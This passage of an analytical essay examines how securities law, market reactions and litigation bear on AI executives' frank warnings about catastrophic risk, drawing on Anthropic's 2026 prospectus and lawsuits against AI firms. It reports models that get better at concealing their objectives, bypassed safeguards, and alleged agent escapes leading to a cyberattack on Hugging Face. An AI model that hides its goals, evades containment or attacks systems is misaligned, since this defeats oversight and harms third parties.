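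Rule 10b-5 also bars insiders from trading on material information that the public lacks. A chief executive who keeps quiet about alarming results from an unreleased model may therefore be barred from selling her shares.

### What a company has to disclose

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what goes into a company's filings, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. They must arrange these risks under headings and explain how each one affects the company or its shares. The SEC discourages generic risks that any business could cite, and a company whose discussion runs past 15 pages must add a summary of no more than two pages. Item 105 neither requires nor prohibits stating probabilities. Because it concerns risks to the investment, it covers a danger to other people only if that danger could also hurt shareholders.

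Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, a public company that gives material information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it must give the same information to everyone. The rule applied to Anthropic only once the company went public. After that, Anthropic could no longer share such information privately with investors, as Rule 163B had allowed.

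An executive might cite Regulation FD as a reason not to discuss her fears, but the rule forbids only sharing material information privately with investors or analysts without also making it public. In 2012 Reed Hastings of Netflix announced a viewing record on Facebook, and the SEC investigated whether he had broken the rule. The following year it decided that social media can count as public disclosure if the company has told investors where to look. Regulation FD isn't aimed at briefings for legislators or safety regulators, so an executive can still give them dangerous details in confidence.

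### Three sentences about the same belief

Suppose Helen Tranter, the fictional chief executive, now puts the chance that AI kills most people at 15%, up from 8%, and her company is about to sell shares. The table shows how the rules apply to three sentences she might use.

| Rule | "I put extinction at 15%." | "We cannot rule out severe harm." | "Our systems are safe." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-jumping | Low risk, and lower still more than 30 days before filing | Low risk | Higher risk, because it helps to sell the shares |
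| Rule 10b-5 | Lawful if sincere | Arguably a half-truth | Possibly fraud |
| Section 11, if in the prospectus | Lawful if sincere and she hides nothing that contradicts it | Arguably misleading | Probable liability |
| Item 105 | More than it asks for | A start, but she must say how the harm would hurt the company | Fails, since it discloses no risk |
| Regulation FD, after the sale | Fine in public, but not for chosen investors only | The same | The same |

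The middle column is the hardest to judge. "We cannot rule out severe harm" has the same weakness as "non-zero chance", because it is true if the probability is 15% but suggests that the risk is remote. In 1996 a federal judge in New York wrote that a warning is no defence for a hiker who mentions a possible ditch when he is nearly certain that the Grand Canyon is one foot ahead. Tranter isn't nearly certain of anything, so an investor would probably struggle to win a case on that sentence alone. The sentence would be harder to defend if she had internal documents that described the danger as substantial.

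"Our systems are safe" could escape liability as well. Judges often dismiss suits over vague corporate boasts, reasoning that no sensible investor relies on them. Tranter might also mean only the products on sale now, while her 15% estimate is about systems nobody has built yet. Hubinger drew that distinction in September, and it can be honest. But if the share price depends on building those later systems, investors could reasonably take "our systems" to include them. Investors who sued would also have to prove what she privately believed, which is difficult if she never wrote it down.

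Even so, the frank sentence is clearly the safest of the three in a lawsuit, and the reassuring one is the riskiest. An executive who says that securities law obliges her to be reassuring is therefore mistaken.

The law does make the vague sentence attractive. It is harder to sue over than "safe" and less quotable than "15%", and a law firm's job is to limit its client's liability, not to inform the public. A number can also become outdated. If Tranter's estimate rose to 30%, she could no longer repeat the old one, and courts disagree about when a speaker must correct an earlier statement that is no longer accurate. So a lawyer can reasonably advise against giving a figure, but the executive chooses whether to follow that advice.

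### Anthropic's prospectus

In September, Anthropic was about to face this choice. The State of AI, a newsletter, pointed out that the company, whose alignment lead had just put the chance of extinction above 10%, would soon have to describe its risks in a document that its officers and directors sign. The newsletter argued that talking about existential risk had until then been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic because it set the company apart from its competitors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) includes some mock risk factors, written out of curiosity about how the lawyers would word the real ones.

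Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 (about 28%) in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 (at most 15%) for SpaceX, which she calls a rival. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, more than four times Meta's 15,600.

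The length of a filing is a poor measure of its candour. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words in its own offering, presumably few of them about catastrophic risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Lawyers have good reason to add warnings, because more warnings mean fewer omissions to sue over, but they also give readers more to get through.

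ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the filing's central sentence on catastrophe in full. It begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and also lists regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. They are concerned that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and run it without appropriate safeguards, and especially if they misuse it, turn it into a weapon or give it a great deal of autonomy.

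In that sentence, the company reports that concerns exist without saying whose they are or whether it shares them. The danger is also conditional, and an investor might assume that a company famous for its safety work would keep the condition from being met. But Anthropic admits elsewhere in the filing that its safeguards "are incomplete", and that people "have been and may in the future again" be able to get round them. Together, the two passages imply that the condition for catastrophe is already partly met, though Anthropic doesn't state that conclusion in the filing.

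The filing is much blunter about particular dangers. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights several more admissions. Anthropic's model Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

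Those admissions are partly due to case law. Investors sued Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as something that might happen when it already had, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let the main part of the case go ahead. Since then, lawyers have been careful to write that problems "have" occurred as well as that they "may". Companies are more candid about past events because they can lose in court for calling them hypothetical, but they don't face the same pressure to disclose beliefs about the future.

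The sentence about humanity includes no probability, so Nolan had to add Amodei's range from his public statements. "Within our organization" covers both Amodei and Hubinger, but a reader who didn't know that might think it meant only a few worried researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has followed Anthropic closely for years, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as prosaic, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Hubinger feared something close to this, but Anthropic presented it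 to investors mainly as a way to keep up with competitors.

Mowshowitz's charge holds up well for the overall judgment but less well for the details, since a company that wanted to hide the danger would be unlikely to disclose that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives. There is also an innocent explanation for the missing number. A prospectus is a statement by the whole company, and the directors may not agree on a figure. The company would also have to defend any number well enough to satisfy the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), who share the liability.

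But Anthropic didn't need to adopt a figure as its own. It could have written: "Our chief executive has publicly estimated a 10% to 25% chance that things go very badly wrong, and the head of our alignment science puts human extinction above 10% within a decade. Others here disagree, and nobody can verify these estimates." Assuming some people there do disagree, each clause reports an opinion that somebody holds. *Omnicare* protects such statements, and Item 105 allows them.

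Anthropic is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over the omission, because judges assess whether a document misleads in light of everything investors already know, and Amodei's range was widely reported. An executive who had never given a number could use the same sentence, and it would then conceal much more. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the filing as a precedent for later offerings. If other companies' lawyers copy the wording, "concerns have been raised" could become standard language for firms whose leaders have not told the public what they believe.

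### Calls to stop the sale

Some people thought that a company issuing such warnings shouldn't be selling shares. The earliest prominent call came from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa* (2026) reported on 10 September that, after Coxon's warning, he wanted Anthropic investigated and its stock-market debut halted. That was more than six weeks before the public filing, so Sacks can't have been reacting to the wording of the published prospectus.

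In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggests that the fears are overblown and says, "I think this is becoming a panic." His two positions are compatible if he thought Anthropic was frightening people to promote itself, since the SEC does care about promotion before a sale. But if the warnings were sincere, the securities-law remedy was to put them in the prospectus, which Anthropic was already doing.

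In October Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, also asked Anthropic in a letter to pause. *Block the IPO* (Scherer, 2026) quotes his reason, which was the company's "unusually direct public statements" that AI may be developing faster than society can understand and control. Levine had no power to stop the offering, but his letter shows that frankness can cause a company trouble that the securities rules don't. A company that had said less would have given Levine less to quote, and Anthropic itself warned investors of a "political backlash" over its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

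Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei the day after the filing. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that Warren was deeply concerned about the risks in the prospectus. She asked whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with its models' abilities and how going public would affect the danger. Most of her other questions were about money, including spending commitments that the company can't cancel and how much of its growth comes from customers with no financial ties to it. She wanted answers by 3 November. The Common Dreams headline, *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (2026), stresses the financial side.

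On the same day, three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, sent a separate letter to Anthropic and four other companies. They asked for a list of incidents in which models had escaped control or people had bypassed safeguards, and for notice of any new incident within 48 hours, or 24 if it involved critical infrastructure. Their request would produce much more information than Item 105 does, because a company can mention in a risk factor that safeguards have failed without saying how often, when, or what happened next.

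None of this stopped the sale, and the SEC had little power to stop it on the grounds that worried Levine. American securities law works by disclosure, so the SEC can block a registration statement that is incomplete or misleading, but not because the business is dangerous or the shares are a bad buy. A company could in principle tell investors that its product will probably kill them and still sell them shares. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopoly, seems to have seen this. He set aside whether Anthropic's safety warnings were sincere and argued that nobody could trust its accounts. *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) makes the same case after the company revealed nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, and objects that its 2026 results had not been formally audited.

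The day after Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 each, Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) complained that the law makes a company warn the people who buy its shares, and that nobody asked everyone else. Anyone can read the prospectus for free, so the rest of the public did get a warning, but it was written for shareholders. For instance, Anthropic warned that a serious accident with another company's AI could cause "broad reputational damage" to the industry and hurt Anthropic's business. People who will never own a share could learn more from Hubinger's post.

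## Whether frank warnings move markets

Securities law doesn't stop an executive from saying something that lowers a share price, as long as everyone can hear it at the same time. She might still hesitate because pension funds own AI shares, and saying she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten could cost many people money within hours. That would excuse her silence only if such statements move prices and the harm outweighs what people lose by not knowing.

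### Separating the news from the market

Shares fall for all sorts of reasons, so a fall after a grim interview doesn't show that the interview caused it. Economists try to isolate the effect of a piece of news with an event study. They start by working out how far a share usually moves when the whole market moves. If it has tended to move 1.5 times as far, its "beta" is 1.5. Suppose the share falls 5% on the day of the interview and the market falls 2%. Economists would have expected the share to fall 3% anyway, which leaves 2 points to blame on the news:

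unexplained change = actual change − (beta × market change) = −5% − (1.5 × −2%) = −2%

Those 2 points mean little if the share price often strays that far from its usual pattern on days without news. That figure also includes the effect of anything else the company announced that day.

### The September warnings

By Wednesday 9 September, Jacob Coxon's resignation post and Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% were both public. The next day the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.6%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026) attributes the fall to oil prices and reports that it was the index's fourth loss in a row. Monday had been a public holiday, so the losses began the previous Friday, before Coxon resigned. A fall in AI shares might not show up in an index of the whole market, but the estimate clearly didn't cause a crash.

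Prices moved more after the weekend in which Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman supported the idea. On Monday 14 September the S&P 500 fell 0.48%. The table applies the event-study calculation to that day's price changes, as reported in Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) and APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026). It assumes that every share has a beta of 2, so each one should have fallen about 1% with the market. That beta is probably too high for the software companies.

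| Shares | Actual change | Unexplained change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.4% | −2.4 points |
| SpaceX | −2% | −1 point |
| Arm, Marvell, Applied Materials (chips and chipmaking tools) | −7.1% to −9.7% | −6.1 to −8.7 points |
| Adobe, Intuit, Autodesk (software) | +5.3% to +7.8% | +6.3 to +8.8 points |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto, Okta (cybersecurity) | +12% to +14% | +13 to +15 points |

Nvidia's 2.4-point fall could be an ordinary bad day. The falls in the third row are harder to explain that way, so the weekend's statements probably moved prices.

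But the pattern looks nothing like fear of extinction, which would have given investors no reason to buy Adobe. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning while the chipmakers sank. The split seems to have lasted, since Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, finished the day up 2.79%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell data-centre equipment much more than those that buy it, because the buyers could stop building and keep profiting from what they already had. Cybersecurity firms stood to gain if people took Amodei's warning about swarms of hacking agents seriously.

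So investors were mainly reacting to the prospect of less spending on chips, and many doubted that spending would fall. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a halt to training. Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS called the debate a significant new risk for chipmakers but didn't expect a drastic slowdown. An executive who states a probability without proposing to slow down gives investors much less reason to trade.

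Shares of SoftBank, a big investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo that Monday. Altman had endorsed slowing down, but he had also said that OpenAI's share sale would probably wait until 2027, which delayed SoftBank's chance to cash in. An event study can't separate the effects of two pieces of news that came out on the same weekend.

The September losses were gone within about three weeks. Nvidia reached its highest price ever on 6 October, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite set a record the same day. Figures in Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026) imply that this record was at least 4% above the index's close on 14 September.

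### What investors think about extinction

In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts whether they cared about the warnings that were then spreading. Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P said no, and that the question "Does this company end civilization?" did not come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even be good for business, because frightened companies and governments would have to spend on AI to defend themselves against AI. Singh also said that a company touring investors before a share sale wants this kind of attention.

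Others disagreed. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that views were "all over the map" and that some people feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic, shrinking other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, found it telling that Amodei had put a number on the danger, but he was much more worried about an ordinary failure, like the faulty CrowdStrike update that hurt that company's share price a few years ago.

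The most pessimistic predictions concerned Anthropic's listing. Duprey (2026), in *Chamath Palihapitiya*, reports that Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, compared the company to a tobacco firm that knows its cigarettes kill people and goes public before disclosing it. David Sacks argued that Anthropic would have to disavow its own researchers or admit that it shared their fears, and that either would threaten the sale.

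Kedrosky's worry about politics fits the longer record better than Palihapitiya's. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by the type of AI risk they covered, then tested whether investors earned extra returns for holding shares that were sensitive to each type of news. Only the category labelled "misinformation" passed this test reliably, and its coverage peaked mostly on news about regulation, such as the EU's AI Act. Articles about AI systems failing or escaping control didn't produce a usable measure. Shen had expected that category to matter little at this stage, and the data stop eight months before Coxon's post, so investors may have started to care since then.

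### Why nobody can collect on the end of the world

Investors' calm would be more reassuring if they stood to lose money by being wrong about extinction. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back later for less. But a short seller who correctly expects extinction in 2035 earns nothing from the extinction itself, because neither she nor anyone who could pay her will be alive. She can profit only if other investors become frightened and sell before then. Share prices could therefore stay high even if many investors privately agreed with Hubinger.

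A rational investor might mark down AI shares if AI seemed more likely to kill everyone. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people buying AI shares as insurance: if AI takes their jobs, the shares should soar. With a 1% chance each year of such an upheaval, AI shares in the model cost about twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. The insurance is worthless if the upheaval kills everyone, so the premium shrinks as that becomes more likely. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper, and Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, admits to errors in it, but this step is simple and looks right. Even so, an executive can't use it to predict which way her warning would push the price, because the warning can persuade people both that AI is deadlier than they thought and that it is more powerful.

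Interest rates are a better place to look for fear of extinction. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that if people expected AI to end badly, they would want to spend their money while they could, so rates would rise and most assets would get cheaper. On the simplest theory, a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, or about 1% a year, should add roughly one percentage point to the rate lenders ask for. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 4.96% on the Friday before Amodei's essay and 4.98% on the Monday after it. It touched 5% in between, which Choe attributes to oil. Either investors didn't believe the warnings, or they had already allowed for them, or they were focused on other things.

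### Anthropic's listing

On 19 November Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, above the expected range (Katz, 2026, *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares rose 17% on their first day (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*), opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*).

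Buyers had been able to read about "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for more than three weeks. Direct Message News reports that Amodei promised at the opening bell to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing AI systems. So frankness didn't make the sale fail, and Palihapitiya and Sacks were wrong about that.

The warnings were public before trading began, so any effect they had on the value of the company was already reflected in the $83 offer price. The 17% first-day rise therefore doesn't show that investors ignored the warnings or liked them. It shows that the banks set the price below what buyers would pay, as they usually do. Figures kept by Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, put the average first-day rise in the United States since 1980 at just under a fifth. An event study can't measure the effect of the warnings either, because a share that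 has never traded has no price history from which to estimate its beta. And buyers who believed in a 10% chance of extinction had no reason to discount Anthropic's shares more than a supermarket's, since extinction would make both worthless.

The warnings may still have lowered Anthropic's valuation. In September Duprey wrote about a possible valuation of $2.3 trillion, but the company was worth $1.3 trillion at the close of its first day of trading (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The $2.3 trillion figure was a guess, though, and the slump in AI shares could explain most of the gap. Nvidia had lost about 39% of its value between its October peak and the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

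That slump had little to do with fears of catastrophe. The next day Anthropic fell 8.5% to $88.91, the Nasdaq fell 5.3% and Nvidia fell 14%. Bomey lists as causes declining confidence in AI spending, tighter credit and the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month. Voters had also just backed bans on new data centres. Huang had been more reassuring about extinction than anyone else in the industry, and Nvidia's shares did much worse that autumn than in the week of the warnings.

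### Bank runs

The best precedent for keeping quiet to protect a market comes from banking. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how fear alone can ruin a healthy bank. A bank might have 100 depositors who have each put in $1,000. It keeps $20,000 in cash and lends $80,000 to people building factories. The borrowers will repay with interest once the factories are finished, but if the bank calls in the loans early, it can recover only $40,000 from the half-built factories.

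On a normal day a few depositors want their money and the cash covers them. If all 100 ask at once, the bank can raise only $60,000, so the last 40 people in the queue get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore hurry to the front, even if she is sure that the factories are sound. Because it is sensible for each depositor to do what the others do, a rumour can be enough to start a run. The bank then fails and the factories stay half built, even though everyone in the queue acted rationally.

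Bank supervisors keep some information secret because disclosing it could move markets. American regulators score every bank from 1 (best) to 5, and a bank may not publish its score. In October 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent tens of billions of pounds to RBS and HBOS, two banks close to collapse, and revealed the loans only in November 2009. One drawback was that Lloyds' shareholders voted in the meantime to buy HBOS without knowing about the loans.

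An executive could say that the AI industry has become similarly fragile. The resemblance is real but gives her case little support. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion, and much of the industry depends on borrowing. If lenders lost confidence, a company with a sound business could run out of money.

Unlike bank depositors, Anthropic's shareholders can't demand their money back. They can only sell their shares to somebody else, and the company keeps its $81.3 billion whatever happens to the price. Lenders can refuse to lend again, but if they do so because the borrower's boss puts the chance of disaster at one in ten, and because regulation might follow, they are acting on relevant information about the borrower.

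The bigger difference is that fear causes bank runs, so a bank is less likely to fail when its supervisor keeps a weak score secret. Keeping quiet about extinction doesn't make it less likely, unless the separate excuse about racing governments is right. The officials who know the bank's score can also inspect the bank, order it to raise money, or close it. An AI executive who keeps her own estimate to herself is more like a bank that hides its score from its supervisor as well as the public.

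Even in banking, regulators keep only some of what they know secret. Every quarter the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American deposits, publishes the number of "problem banks" and their total assets without naming any of them. The Bank of England did something similar with AI in October 2025. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned publicly that share prices looked stretched, especially those of technology companies focused on AI. Few institutions have more reason to worry about starting a market panic, but the committee decided that a public warning about the whole sector was worth the risk.

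### Destroying value and correcting a price

A bank run destroys value when depositors force the bank to abandon half-built factories, but a share price can fall without destroying anything. Suppose Helen Tranter's company trades at $100 a share, but she privately believes that its next model is too dangerous to release, which would make the shares worth $80. If she says so, the price drops and the current owners lose $20 a share. If she keeps quiet, a teachers' pension fund that buys shares next week at $100 takes the same loss when the truth comes out. Her silence shifts the loss from the sellers to the fund without reducing it.

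Investors might also overreact and push the price down to $60. People who had to sell that week would get less than their shares were worth, and a company trying to raise money would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A big enough fall could also hurt people who own no shares, because households would spend less and firms would stop hiring. September's falls were small and soon reversed, but a much more alarming statement, such as a chief executive announcing that a model had escaped and couldn't be shut down, might cause more damage.

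The risk of moving markets is a reason for an executive to take care over how she gives a warning. She can publish it when the markets are closed, as companies often do with their results. Amodei's essay and Altman's interview both appeared on a Saturday, which gave investors until Monday to read them. She can also explain what the warning means for the business so that nobody has to guess, and neither step takes more than a few days.

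It would also be odd for an AI company to treat moving prices as something it must never do. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the gap in returns between the shares that benefit most from AI and those that benefit least is wider around the release of major models. The software companies that recovered on 14 September had fallen sharply earlier because investors expected AI to undercut them. AI companies launch models anyway, and their executives don't apologise to shareholders in companies such as Adobe. When an executive whose own fortune is in AI shares worries about other people's savings only when the news is bad, the concern sounds self-interested.

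## Whether candour becomes evidence in court

A lost lawsuit worries executives more than a fall in the share price, because the loss falls on one company, and sometimes on one executive, rather than on many owners. In October 2026, Axios illustrated the lawyers' case by imagining a plaintiff's lawyer telling a jury that Altman and Amodei told the world AI was dangerous and then sold it to the jurors' kids. The column called candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation" and predicted that general counsels would push for less of it.

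Plaintiffs have since done much of what Axios imagined. On 12 November four nonprofits filed a lawsuit that relies heavily on executives' warnings, and four days later California sued OpenAI.

### From a warning to a verdict

Suppose Helen Tranter gives her 15% estimate on a podcast. A year later her company's chatbot tells a man to take twice the safe dose of his heart medicine, and he dies. His widow sues in federal court, and her lawyer wants to play the podcast to the jury.

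Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts the opposing party's own statements, which lawyers still call party admissions even when the speaker admitted nothing. The exemption also covers statements by people a company has authorised to speak, and by employees about their own work while employed. A plaintiff could therefore probably use Evan Hubinger's post about extinction against Anthropic, even though Anthropic declined to comment on it.

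The committee that drafted the rule exempted party admissions from the usual requirement of first-hand knowledge and the usual limits on opinions, so Tranter couldn't keep the podcast out by saying that her 15% was a guess. She also couldn't answer it by playing an interview in which she called her products safe, because her own side's statements are still hearsay when she offers them as proof. She could ask the judge to let the jury hear the rest of the same passage if fairness required it, which gives lawyers a reason to want a hedge in the same sentence as the claim.

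But the podcast also has to be relevant. The widow needs to show that the company knew, or should have known, that its chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicines. Tranter's opinion of an AI that nobody has built yet is very weak evidence of that. Under Rule 403, a judge can also exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A defendant's estimate of the odds that her industry will kill the jurors would be highly prejudicial. Many judges would probably keep the podcast out.

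The podcast would hurt Tranter much more in court if the harm matched the warning. If she had said, "Our agents sometimes break out of their test environment and we don't always notice," and her agents then broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers would play the clip at the start of the trial.

Even then, the hospital might be able to prove the same thing without the clip. Negligence depends on what a reasonably careful company would have foreseen, and courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, as a federal appeals court did with asbestos makers in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). A company that had never mentioned escaping agents couldn't plead ignorance of the danger if other researchers were publishing papers about it.

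An executive's private knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which a jury adds to punish the defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. An executive who describes a danger and then ships the product has helped prove that she was conscious of it. Whether she disregarded it depends on what her company did next. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that a jury can't punish a defendant for conduct unrelated to the plaintiff's harm, so Tranter's fears about superintelligence shouldn't raise an award over heart pills. Keeping quiet can also lead to punitive damages, because California's definition of fraud includes intentionally concealing a material fact in order to injure somebody or deprive them of their rights.

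### What the nonprofits quote

The four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies that build AI. They write in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies "have been frank", and give the evidence in paragraphs 7 to 11.

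| Company | Whose words | What the plaintiffs quote |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, 2015 | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" |
| OpenAI | Altman's blog, 2015 | superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence |
| OpenAI | Altman, 2016 | he prepares "for survival" in case AI attacks |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, 2025 | about 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
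| Anthropic | amended prospectus, November 2026 | the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, 2014 and 2023 | "summoning the demon"; "civilization destruction" |
| Google | a Google DeepMind paper, 2025 | human-level AI could "permanently destroy humanity" |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | "many important concerns", including keeping control of superintelligence |

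Here candour does hurt the companies. The plaintiffs use the executives almost as expert witnesses, writing "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong" and adding that independent experts agree. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarises the charge as knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks, and quoting the executives is the easiest way to prove that the companies knew of those risks.

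But companies that said less were sued too. Zuckerberg's sentence acknowledges danger only very mildly, and Meta is a defendant on the same terms as Anthropic. The same passage uses a research paper to represent Google and includes nothing from Demis Hassabis. Amodei's 25% is the only probability in those paragraphs, so an executive who avoids numbers but still talks about demons gains very little.

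Some of the quotations may never count as evidence. Altman made both 2015 statements before OpenAI existed, and he isn't a defendant in this case, so they are hard to treat as OpenAI's admissions. The suit is in a California court, where the rule on employees' statements is narrower than the federal one and a plaintiff generally has to show that the company authorised the person to speak for it. That would cover a chief executive but might not cover a researcher posting on X. The plaintiffs don't have to prove any of this at this stage, so they can still put the quotations in their complaint, where reporters will read them.

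The nonprofits want an injunction, not punitive or other damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under California's Unfair Competition Law. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the injunction would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and would forbid AI from directing research into stronger AI. This makes the executives' forecasts more relevant than in the widow's case, because a court deciding whether to forbid something has to consider what will happen if it doesn't. But the forecasts couldn't frighten a jury, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges decide claims under this law.

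The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies are breaking a law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. They also have to show that they lost money or property themselves, and Altman's remarks can't help them prove that. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of danger persuasive but the case for the injunction "considerably more difficult". The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also doubted that anyone could sue to prevent a disaster.

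Talking openly about a joint pause may also create legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. Competition law is a decent reason for an executive not to negotiate a joint pause with her rivals on a podcast. She can still ask Congress for one, because American courts protect petitions to the government even when competitors make them together.

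### What California quotes

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Bonta quotes no executive by name in the first nine paragraphs of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. But he alleges that the company had been warning of cyberattacks by AI "for nearly a decade", which helps him argue that this one was "entirely foreseeable".

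Bonta then sets those warnings beside OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models in secure environments, with strict controls and constant oversight. He calls these assurances misleading, alleging that OpenAI left safeguards off its experimental models, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Bonta's argument about foreseeability would be somewhat weaker without the warnings, but he could still point to OpenAI's own tests of its models' hacking ability and to the signs he says it missed in the weeks before the attack. Without the assurances, he could no longer say that OpenAI misled anyone, and would have to rely on the danger itself, which he also calls a public nuisance.

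Warning of danger while claiming to have it under control hurts OpenAI more than either statement would alone. A company that only warns of danger has been honest, but one that also says it has the danger under control has made a claim about its own conduct that investigators can check. As in a shareholder suit, an honest estimate of risk is very hard to disprove, but a promise of constant oversight is easy to disprove if nobody was watching.

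Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear an irreversible loss of control, and an executive's silence would not have prevented that quotation.

These are allegations, and OpenAI may have good answers to them. But they show what a public prosecutor thinks will persuade a judge.

### Calling a product safe

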